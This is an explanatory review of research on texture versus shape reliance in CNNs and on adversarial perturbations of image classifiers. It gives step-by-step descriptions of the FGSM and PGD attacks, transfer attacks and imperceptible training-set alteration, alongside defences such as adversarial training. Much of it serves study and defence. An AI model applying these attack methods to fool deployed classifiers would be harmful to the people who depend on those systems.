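The standard ResNet-50 keeps 80% of its accuracy when the texture in images is reduced, but only 28% when the images are cut into small pieces and shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and depend mostly on local shape. Shuffling small pieces also reduces people's accuracy the most, but far less than it reduces the network's. CLIP's results are the closest to people's overall.

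"Local shape" here covers a range of sizes. The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so pieces of the coarse grid are about 75 pixels wide and pieces of the fine grid about 37. Much of what the ResNet-50 needs seems to fit in a 75-pixel piece but not in a 37-pixel one, which suggests a wheel or a head rather than a whole car or dog. The cuts themselves may cause part of the drop, since the fine grid adds many more false edges, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts could affect the results. The scoring rule was also strict, because an answer counted only if its probability exceeded 50%. When the most probable category counted instead, retained accuracy for small pieces rose from 28% to 36%, but the pattern remained.

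In 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, too, disrupting local shape reduced the network's accuracy more than reducing texture did. As might be expected, classes such as corn, zebras, stone walls and spider's webs depended unusually little on local shape. But when texture was reduced, retained accuracy averaged only 62% on this harder task, compared with 80% on the 16 categories. Texture evidently matters more when a network has to tell apart similar things, such as breeds of dog.

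Better training reduced the dependence on local shape. The two ResNet-50s in the table have the same design, but the one trained longer, with more varied altered training images and stronger regularization, keeps 62%, while the other keeps 28%. Modern training isn't always enough, since EfficientNet keeps only 24%.

The features a network relies on also depend on the type of picture. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five medical collections and five collections of satellite and aerial photographs. The medical networks depended more on colour than networks for everyday photographs did, which fits the role of stains and skin tones in diagnosis. One medical collection consisted of greyscale chest X-rays, so colour could play no part in it. Reducing texture hurt the networks for satellite and aerial pictures the most. From above, fields and residential areas look like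 textures and have no characteristic outline. These results are evidence against a fixed preference built into CNNs, since networks of the same design learned to rely on whatever distinguished the classes in their training data.

### How much of a cue is left

If suppressing a cue barely lowers a network's accuracy, the network may not need the cue, or the cue may still be there. *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) makes this objection to the suppression experiment, and measurements by Burgert and colleagues support it. At nearly the same setting as in the experiment, the bilateral filter left about half of the fine detail on two different measures. Shuffling the small pieces reduced two measures of shape to between 15% and 21% of their original values. So the network that kept 80% of its accuracy "without texture" still had a good deal of texture to work with, and shuffling disrupted shape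 much more thoroughly than the filter removed texture. Burgert and colleagues accept that their method reduces cues without eliminating them.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this by comparing alterations that do equal damage. They described each picture with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements of its detail at several scales, and found the combinations of measurements that best separate the 16 categories in unaltered pictures. They then computed

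J = (spread between categories) / (spread within categories)

damage = 1 − J_altered / J_original

If an alteration halves J, the damage is 0.5. This puts blurring and distortion on one scale, even though their settings can't be compared directly.

Blur lowered the accuracy of each of five CNNs more than distortion did at similar levels of damage. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what the 2025 experiment suggested. They limit the conclusion to the alterations, models, pictures and measurements they used.

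The reversal may not come from the matching alone, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations. They replaced the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur, and the shuffled pieces with a smooth warping of the picture, which avoids false edges. At one representative setting of each, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy with blur and 72% with warping, and four of the five CNNs showed the same order. So the new alterations already pointed to the new conclusion before any matching. Gaussian blur also softens outlines, so some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may be a loss of shape. Which cue a CNN relies on more seems to depend on how the experimenter removes each one.

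### Separate pictures for shape and texture

Kim and colleagues made pictures that contain only one of the cues, so they didn't have to put shape and texture in conflict or remove either from a picture. Their collection, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 pictures in 20 classes. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. They count a pattern as texture if it repeats within patches of various sizes, and as shape if it is a geometric structure that doesn't repeat.

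As a check that the cues were recognisable, 88 people each classified 100 pictures drawn from the new collection and the cue-conflict set. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. For the new pictures, it was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. For the cue-conflict pictures, it was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, so people often disagreed about the texture even when asked to name it. This weakens comparisons between people and networks on those pictures, since people may sometimes have answered by shape because they couldn't identify the texture. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that many of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

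The new score uses the position of the right answer in the network's ranking of all its labels:

sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1/r_i

where N is the number of pictures and r_i is the rank of the correct label for picture i. A correct first choice scores 1, a second choice 1/2 and a hundredth choice 1/100. Kim and colleagues compute this separately for shape and texture, so a network can score well on both or badly on both. They also report a texture preference, which is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two.

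On the new pictures, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, close to an even balance, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. Across 32 versions of ResNet-50 with different training, results on the two tests differed most for adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures altered to fool it. On the cue-conflict pictures, adversarially trained networks seemed to have a greater shape preference than networks trained specifically to use shape. On the new pictures, adversarial training did not significantly change a network's preference or make it more sensitive to either cue. Methods that mix or mask training pictures raised sensitivity to both cues, which a ratio alone could not show. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet also tended to be more sensitive to both.

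REFINED-BIAS has a weakness as a test of preference, because its cues never compete. A score of 0.49 means a network ranks hourglasses by their shape about as well as it ranks coral by its texture. The score doesn't predict how the network would classify an hourglass with a coral texture. Kim and colleagues also validated the test partly by checking that training methods had the effects they expected, for example that shape-focused training raised shape preference. But a test that contradicted those expectations might have been right. The evidence from human raters is stronger because it doesn't depend on such expectations.

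### The same pieces in a different arrangement

None of these tests isolates whole shape. A network might identify a clock from a few fragments of its rim and hands, wherever they are. Doshi and colleagues tested whole shape with visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network that only detects which pieces are present can't tell the two pictures apart.

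A text-to-image generator made the pairs by removing noise in small steps. At each step, it computed a correction that would make the picture look more like the first animal, then rearranged the pieces and computed another for the second animal. It put the second correction back into the original order and added it to the first, so the picture gradually came to show the first animal in the original arrangement and the second when rearranged.

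The test has 72 pairs of pictures and nine animals. A model earns a point only if it names both pictures in a pair correctly, so guessing would score about 1.2% (1/9 × 1/9). This rule makes the scores look low, because a model that named half of the individual pictures correctly, with independent errors, would score only 25%.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Both pictures correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33 × 33 pixels | 61.3% | 5.5% |
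| Vision transformer ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained on pictures without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on pictures with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |

Two transformers with almost equal ImageNet accuracy differ by 54 points on this test. The best models came close to the score of people who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds. ResNet-50 solved 12 of the 72 pairs. The BagNets, which can use only small patches, stayed near chance. They are a useful control because a network might have recognised an animal just from the joins between pieces, which differ in the two arrangements.

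Training on repainted pictures, adversarial training, and passing on only the strongest activity in each layer all raised shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. A network can evidently learn to ignore texture without learning how the parts of an object fit together. The two scores were still correlated across all 86 models, at 0.64.

Doshi and colleagues also looked for the mechanism by blocking some exchanges between patches in trained transformers. DINOv2's anagram score fell sharply when patches in its middle layers could use information only from patches one or two away, but barely changed when they could use information only from patches further away. The label-trained transformer depended less on distant patches.

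A high score is therefore good evidence that a model uses the arrangement of parts, but a low score is harder to interpret. The pictures imitate paintings in black on a grey background, and a network trained only on ImageNet photographs may do badly because of that style, whereas SigLIP and DINOv2 learned from much larger and more varied collections.

### Small drawings and a claim about architecture

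In a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Kayyam argues that the texture bias is real and goes further than the original experiment, claiming that purely feed-forward CNNs, in which signals travel in one direction, favour texture because of their design. Their filters respond to small areas, and pooling, which summarises neighbouring responses, discards exact positions. On this view, more data won't solve the problem, and researchers need other designs, for example with feedback connections. The published version, *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, argues that researchers who report a shape bias have usually mistaken sensitivity to pieces of contour for an understanding of whole shape.

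The supporting experiment used drawings of 28 × 28 pixels in which squares always had stripes and circles always had dots, so a network could learn the task from either shape or texture. Size and position varied at random. Kayyam trained four kinds of small network from scratch on 5,000 drawings, ten times each, without altering the drawings during training. All learned the task almost perfectly. When the test drawings combined squares with dots and circles with stripes, accuracy fell sharply because the networks classified by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the suppression test gave the same result as the conflict test. Textured versions of two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, gave similar results.

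The design avoids several of the earlier problems. The texture stays inside the object, both cues predict the label perfectly, and no style-transfer program blends them. But the cues still affect different amounts of the picture. A square 14 pixels wide covers 196 pixels and a circle of the same width about 154, so the two shapes differ by only about 42 pixels at the corners, while stripes and dots differ across the whole interior. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 64 times as many pixels as the drawings and room for details they lack, such as wheels, ears and handles. The drawings can show that small networks rely on texture when it is the easier of two perfect cues, but not that a large model trained on millions of varied photographs must do the same.

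These results are also weak evidence that convolution causes the texture bias. One of the four networks was a plain layered network without convolution's small repeated filters, and it too did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the cause may lie in the drawings. A CNN that passed on only its strongest activity relied less on texture, but Kayyam acknowledges that this improvement did not carry over to the textured digits and clothing.

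Larger experiments also count against the strong version of the claim. The CNNs that Hermann and colleagues trained on conflicting cues learned shape at least as easily as texture, and training on repainted photographs gave ResNet-50 a strong shape bias. Kayyam would answer that such training changes the behaviour but not the mechanism. Training on repainted pictures hardly improved scores on the anagrams, which offers some support for this view. But Lu and colleagues' developmental schedule did make a ResNet-50 better at such arrangements without changing its design. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that CNNs trained in the usual way make little use of whole shape. Nobody has yet shown how far training alone can change that.

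### Preference, reliance and arrangement

The researchers disagree about the phrase "texture bias", but they broadly agree that it covers several measurable quantities. Preference is the answer a network gives when cues conflict. Reliance is the accuracy it loses when one cue becomes weaker. Sensitivity to global arrangement is its ability to distinguish pictures that have the same parts in different places. Jiang and colleagues stress that preference and reliance can differ without contradiction. Kayyam likewise separates sensitivity to shape from preference, and Doshi and colleagues found that the ability to use arrangement can stay the same while preference changes.

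The standard ResNet-50 mostly follows the texture in cue-conflict pictures, yet it loses far more accuracy from shuffled small pieces than from smoothed surfaces, and it solves few of the anagrams. A network that recognises objects largely from medium-sized fragments could produce all three results. Shuffling would destroy the fragments, a strong texture across the whole frame could outweigh them, and their positions would matter little to the network. This explanation also fits the silhouette experiments of Baker and colleagues.

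## How adversarial perturbations are made and resisted

Shuffled pieces and borrowed textures are easy to see, but most adversarial perturbations are not. Szegedy and colleagues discovered them in 2013 while testing the assumption that a network gives nearly identical pictures the same label. They took a picture x, chose a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that would produce it:

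minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l

Here f(x) is the network's label for x, and ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Every pixel also had to stay within the valid brightness range. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they used an optimization program that approximates it, and it found a barely visible change for every picture they tried. In one demonstration, AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The average change over 64 examples was 0.65% of the brightness range, or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

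Random noise does far less damage than adversarial perturbations. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations of about 6% of the brightness range reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hard for a person to read, but the network still got 51% of them right.

The photograph that Goodfellow and colleagues altered in 2014 showed a panda, and GoogLeNet labelled the altered version "gibbon". It became the standard example of an adversarial perturbation. They limited the change to each pixel instead of the total change, and most later work does the same. With this limit, a perturbation δ is adversarial for a correctly labelled picture x if

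f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The definition does not refer to human perception, so researchers choose an ε that should be too small to change what the picture shows, usually 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, such as cat, horse and truck.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues also found a much faster way to make perturbations, the fast gradient sign method:

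δ = ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

Here ∂L/∂x is the gradient of the network's error L with respect to the pixel values. The method needs only one gradient calculation. It keeps only the gradient's sign for each pixel value and changes that value by the full ε in the direction that raises the error.

They argued that it works because networks behave almost linearly. Consider a model with a single output, w · x, which multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the products. A perturbation changes the output by

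w · (x + δ) − w · x = w · δ = Σ w_i δ_i

Each term w_i δ_i can be at most ε|w_i|, and it reaches that maximum when δ_i = ε · sign(w_i). If the weights have average size m, the largest possible change is therefore

ε · Σ|w_i| = ε · m · n

A 224 × 224 colour picture has n = 150,528 inputs. If every weight has size m = 0.01 and each input changes by ε = 1/255, changes whose signs match the weights shift the output by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is ε · m · √n, or about 0.015, which is 388 times smaller.

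Suppose this output is the difference between the scores for "cat" and "dog", and the model gives "cat" a probability of 95%. A shift of 5.9 towards "dog" lowers that probability to about 5%, while a random shift of 0.015 changes the original 95% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In both cases, no pixel changes by more than one brightness step.

This account has several gaps. The shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels only if the weights don't shrink as pixels are added. A deep network also passes its input through many layers, each of which can enlarge a difference. Szegedy and colleagues calculated the most that each of AlexNet's eight layers could stretch the distance between two inputs. Multiplied together, their figures allow the whole network to stretch it by a factor of nearly 800,000, but a high upper limit doesn't prove that harmful perturbations exist. Goodfellow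 and colleagues themselves noted that deep networks, unlike linear models, can represent functions that resist small perturbations, though ordinary training doesn't require them to learn such functions.

### Attacks with many steps

In a deep network, the gradient changes as the picture changes, so a direction that raises the error at first may stop doing so. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one:

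1. Start with a random perturbation within the limit ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the error for the picture as it now stands.
3. Move each pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the error.
4. If a value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the limit. Do the same for values outside the valid brightness range.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

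As a formula, each round is

δ ← proj(δ + α · sign(∂L/∂δ))

where "proj" stands for step 4. Suppose a pixel has the value 100, ε is 8 brightness steps and α is 2. The pixel can then take values from 92 to 108. If it starts at 105 and the gradient points upwards, it moves to 107 and then to 109, which step 4 cuts to 108. Changes to other pixels may later reverse the gradient for this one, and it moves back down to 106. The fast gradient sign method can't make such corrections.

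The extra steps make the attack stronger in practice. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that one defended CIFAR-10 network was 60.1% accurate under the one-step method, 51.6% under 20 steps of PGD and 49.8% under 100 steps. If the network were linear within the limit, one step would have found the worst perturbation.

Both methods, as described here, are untargeted, so any wrong answer counts as a success. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label, as in the ostrich demonstration. It changes the pixels to lower the error measured against that label. Targeted attacks are at least as hard as untargeted ones, because every targeted success is also an untargeted success. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes the difference can be large, since an untargeted attack may only have to make the model mistake one breed of dog for another.

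### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues measured how often a perturbation made against one network also misleads others. They split MNIST's 60,000 training digits into two halves and made perturbations against a network trained on the first half. They then tested those perturbations on a network with a different layout trained on the same half, and on a network with the same layout trained on the second half.

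| Change to the test digits | Errors: different layout, same training digits | Errors: same layout, different training digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original perturbations | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Perturbations enlarged to 10% of the brightness range | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 10% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the perturbations transferred only weakly to the network trained on different digits. When enlarged, they caused about sixteen times as many errors as noise of the same strength. Shared training data mattered more than shared layout in this experiment, which involved only three small networks.

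Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. They made perturbations against a deep network and showed the results to a simple linear one. When both were wrong, the two networks chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% when the second model was strongly non-linear. The researchers acknowledged that linearity doesn't explain all the shared mistakes. Averaging the answers of twelve networks gave little protection, with an error rate of 87.9% on perturbations made against just one of them.

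Attacks that are stronger against one network can transfer less well to others. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that perturbations made in many steps transferred somewhat less well than those made in one. The extra steps may fit the perturbation more closely to one network's peculiarities.

### Training on perturbed pictures

The most successful defence so far is adversarial training. It looks for the weights θ that solve

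min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δ_i| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where y is the correct label of picture x. The inner maximization finds the perturbation that raises the error most for the current weights, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower that error. In practice, the training program runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of pictures, updates the weights using the perturbed versions, and then makes new perturbations for the next batch. With the usual ten steps of PGD, each update costs about nine times as much as in ordinary training, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

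Goodfellow and colleagues used a version that needed less computation, training on one-step perturbations. On MNIST, this training reduced a network's error rate under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 90%, consistent with the linear calculation.

One-step training can also fail in ways that are easy to miss. When Kurakin and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, some networks did better on perturbed pictures than on the originals, because the attack had used the correct label to compute the perturbation and the networks had learned to recover the label from the pattern. In catastrophic overfitting, another failure, a network resists the one-step attack but almost no others. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports CIFAR-10 networks that were right on 80% of ordinary pictures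 and 0% of strongly attacked ones, at an ε of 12/255. The problem persists in newer methods. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a strong one-step method that failed this way in half of its runs until the researchers added a safeguard. Training with several steps still gave better results but took several times as much computation.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared published robust networks with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a similar design. The robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ordinary networks' scores came from other publications that used other training methods, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gap. The loss has also shrunk over time, with robust ImageNet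 networks published in 2019 averaging 62.6% accuracy on unaltered pictures and those from 2024 averaging 77.4%. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training slightly reduced error on ordinary pictures, from 0.94% to 0.84%. The usual loss may occur because the network stops using features that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse.

### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

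Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still labels correctly under the strongest known attacks within ε. The standard test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD and one that needs no gradients. A picture counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it.

Even then, a fifth attack might succeed, so the score is an upper bound on the network's robustness. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, therefore also records the results of attacks designed for particular defences. One network's score fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when testers added perturbations made against a related network. The score of another network, whose unusual units pass on only the strongest activity, fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

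Some defences appear strong because they make the gradient random or uninformative, which stops standard attacks without removing the harmful perturbations. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness to classify a picture. Attacks on weak defences have also become easier to automate. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), language models wrote attacks that cut the accuracy of several defended classifiers from about 93% to below 1%. Those defences came from a self-study course, and published research defences may be harder to break.

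For some networks, a mathematical proof also gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. RobustBench lists a small CNN that provably resists every perturbation within ε on 32.24% of test pictures and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. But it labels only 44.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, and most of the top-ranked networks have no such proof.

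### Current records and the limits of scale

The best CIFAR-10 networks now resist attack on nearly three quarters of test pictures. The table includes a result from Huang, Chen and Lin's *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), in which they trained classifiers to produce features similar to those of an image generator.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
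|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255** | | |
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Early adversarial training with PGD (2018) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Huang and colleagues (2026) | 95.1% | 72.0% |
| **ImageNet, ε = 4/255** | | |
| Huang and colleagues (2026) | 76.3% | 56.4% |
| Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse (2024) | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The ImageNet record may be too high. MeanSparse, a component added to a network after adversarial training, seemed to raise the 2024 CIFAR-10 record to 75.3%, but an attack adapted to it brought the score down to 73.1%, below that of the network without it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a robust Swin-L at 62.3%, but that figure comes from only 1,000 pictures and is uncertain by about three points either way. As the title indicates,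 such networks can still categorize pictures differently from people.

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy. They trained CNNs with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures and fitted the error to a formula. For artificial pictures of perfect quality, it reduces to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

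where N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains however large the network and the training set become. According to the fitted formula, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Their own record network used a little over 10^21.

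Part of this ceiling comes from the test. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network had got wrong. If people could label all the other pictures correctly, the three raters' average score on the full test would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged that 727 of the pictures no longer clearly showed the labelled object because the attack had changed their content. With those removed, the network's robust accuracy was 79.5%. The sample of raters was small and not very independent, since all three belonged to the research team, but the result suggests that 100% is the wrong target for CIFAR-10 at this ε.

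Progress since then has been slow, as the forecast implied. The 2024 network was still first on RobustBench in the spring of 2026, and Bunzel noted in July that the newest model in the ranking dated from 2024. Huang and colleagues came within two points of the record using 50 million artificial pictures instead of 300 million, and their network was more accurate on unaltered pictures. This fits Bartoldson and colleagues' view that further gains will have to come mainly from better methods. Huang's result doesn't test the 90% ceiling, which depends on extending the fitted curve across about nine orders of magnitude in computing power, and a different training method could follow a different curve.

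### Large vision-language models

Large vision-language models very probably remain vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. They process pictures with the same kinds of layers as ordinary classifiers, and greater accuracy on normal pictures has not made models resistant. Adversarial training would multiply the high cost of training large vision-language models. Bartoldson and colleagues cite researchers who doubted in 2023 and 2024 that making such large models robust was practical, or even possible.

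Few studies have measured chat models' robustness directly. Bartoldson and colleagues also showed GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked pictures, and it labelled 44% of them correctly, compared with an average of about 64% for the three people. The perturbations had been designed for a different network, so the result measures how well they transferred and is weak evidence of how GPT-4 would fare against perturbations made for it. They did not report GPT-4's score on the unaltered versions, so some of its mistakes may have come from the pictures' tiny size. The chat models of 2026 seem to have no published robust-accuracy figures comparable with those for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers.

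## Non-robust features as an explanation of adversarial examples

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial perturbations alter real information about the class, whereas most early work had treated them as a sign of defects in the network. According to the paper, ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label and that networks use but people don't. A perturbation that changes a network's label from "dog" to "cat" weakens a faint pattern typical of dogs and adds one typical of cats.

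Training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor ears or a tail over a faint pattern that predicts "cat" equally well. Networks trained on similar pictures tend to learn the same faint patterns, which would explain why a perturbation made against one network often causes another to make mistakes.

### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, shifted and scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. It is useful if it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other:

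average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an adversary has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for every input:

average of [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature points to the right class on ordinary pictures, but a small perturbation can make it point to the wrong one.

Suppose a classifier uses two measurements to tell cats (+1) from dogs (−1), and an adversary can change either by up to 0.3. The first measures a large-scale property of the picture. The second measures a faint pattern, and its values are ten times smaller.

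| | Large-scale property | Faint pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average for cats and for dogs | +1 and −1 | +0.1 and −0.1 |
| Standard deviation within each class | 1 | 0.1 |
| Usefulness | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Usefulness under the worst perturbation | 0.49 | −1.41 |

Both measurements separate the classes equally well, so the most accurate classifier gives them equal influence by multiplying the faint pattern by ten. Any positive score means "cat", and a typical cat scores 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. Lowering the large-scale property by 0.3 reduces the score to 1.7, but lowering the faint pattern by the same amount reduces it to −1, which changes the answer to "dog".

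Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this for two classes with bell-shaped distributions. The smaller the differences that distinguish the classes are by the adversary's measure, the more vulnerable the classifier is. Adversarial training makes the classifier less sensitive to these small differences, even though they help it classify ordinary data.

The definitions also connect this account to the earlier one based on linearity. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out what an adversary can do to a feature that is a weighted sum of pixel values. If each value can change by at most ε, then

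robust usefulness = usefulness − ε · Σ|w_i|

where w_i are the weights. The subtracted term is the largest possible shift in the linear account, so the two accounts are compatible. Linearity explains how tiny changes can reverse a feature, and Ilyas and colleagues add that the feature was helping to predict the label.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which, as far as possible, only non-robust features gave the right answer:

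1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, they picked a target class at random.
3. They ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent to make the network assign the picture to the target class. They limited the total change, which would come to about two of the 255 brightness steps per pixel value if spread evenly.
4. They replaced the picture's label with the target class.
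5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, unaltered ones with the correct labels.

To a person, the photographs in the new training set look randomly labeled. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the second network would have learned patterns that don't help with real photographs and done no better than guessing, which scores 10% on CIFAR-10.

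| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine, such as dog, bird and insect. Its scores are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 classes are dog breeds. If the test pictures have the same proportions, a network that always predicted "dog" would score 58%.

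The last row comes from a stricter version of the experiment, in which all pictures of one class get the same new label. For example, every bird is labeled "cat" and every deer "dog". The visible object now also predicts the training label, but a network that learns from it will mislabel the test pictures, labeling a real deer "dog". The new network gave the correct label for 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures and the label that the visible object had in training for 16.2%. It had relied more on the faint patterns, even though it could have used the visible objects.

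As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations against an adversarially trained network, which uses few non-robust features. A network trained on those pictures gave the correct label for only 5.8% of test pictures. For 65.5%, it gave the label that had been paired with the visible object in training. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target version of the experiment on five collections of medical images and got accuracy well above chance on all of them.

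Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks of five designs on the fixed-target pictures. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also misled most often by perturbations made against the original ResNet-50. This fits the idea that perturbations transfer between networks because the networks share non-robust features.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, points out that by the same logic, an attacker could imperceptibly change every picture in a training set, while leaving every label correct, and make the resulting network often mistake cats for birds and dogs for deer.

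### Rebuilding pictures from a robust network's features

The second experiment tried to remove non-robust features from the data. Ilyas and colleagues began with an adversarially trained network and used the activity g(x) in its last layer before the class scores. For each training picture x, they took another training picture at random and changed its pixels over 1,000 steps to minimize

‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂

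where x_r is the rebuilt picture, which receives the label of x. To the robust network, x_r looks like x. Any pattern that the robust network ignores should still come from the random starting picture, so it shouldn't predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures in the ordinary way, without adversarial training. They also rebuilt a set from an ordinary network's features for comparison.

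The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test pictures. The limits apply to the total change ‖δ‖₂ in a picture, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Attack with limit 0.25 | Attack with limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on pictures rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on pictures rebuilt from a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
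| Adversarial, on original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the data made an ordinarily trained network much more robust, so the network's design and the training method can't be the whole cause of the vulnerability. But the network was still far less robust than an adversarially trained one, and it looks weaker still under other attacks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment using AutoAttack, with changes to each pixel value limited to 4/255, and the network classified only about 12% of the test pictures correctly.

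### The discussion in Distill

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper from several researchers, with replies. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the initial sceptics eventually replicated and extended the results. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, for example, showed that networks can learn to classify pictures from their finest detail alone, which looks meaningless to people. The objections were mostly about what the experiments prove.

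One objection was that a network might learn more than non-robust features from the random-target pictures. Because the labels are random, the visible object doesn't help predict them. If the perturbation adds even a trace of a robust feature of the target class, such as a slightly bluer background for "airplane", that trace does help predict the label, and a network can learn from it. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this by training a linear classifier on the random-target pictures using only ten features, all provably robust. It scored 23.5% on the real test pictures.

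Goh calls this a weak lower bound, since a deeper network might extract more from the leak. Goh compares it with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for CIFAR-10, the dataset Goh used. Leaked robust features could then account for more than a third of the accuracy, though guessing alone would give 10%. In the fixed-target version, the same classifier scored 6.8%, worse than guessing, because there the robust features point to the wrong class. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had designed the fixed-target version for this reason. So the lower figure, 43.7%, is better evidence than the 63.3%.

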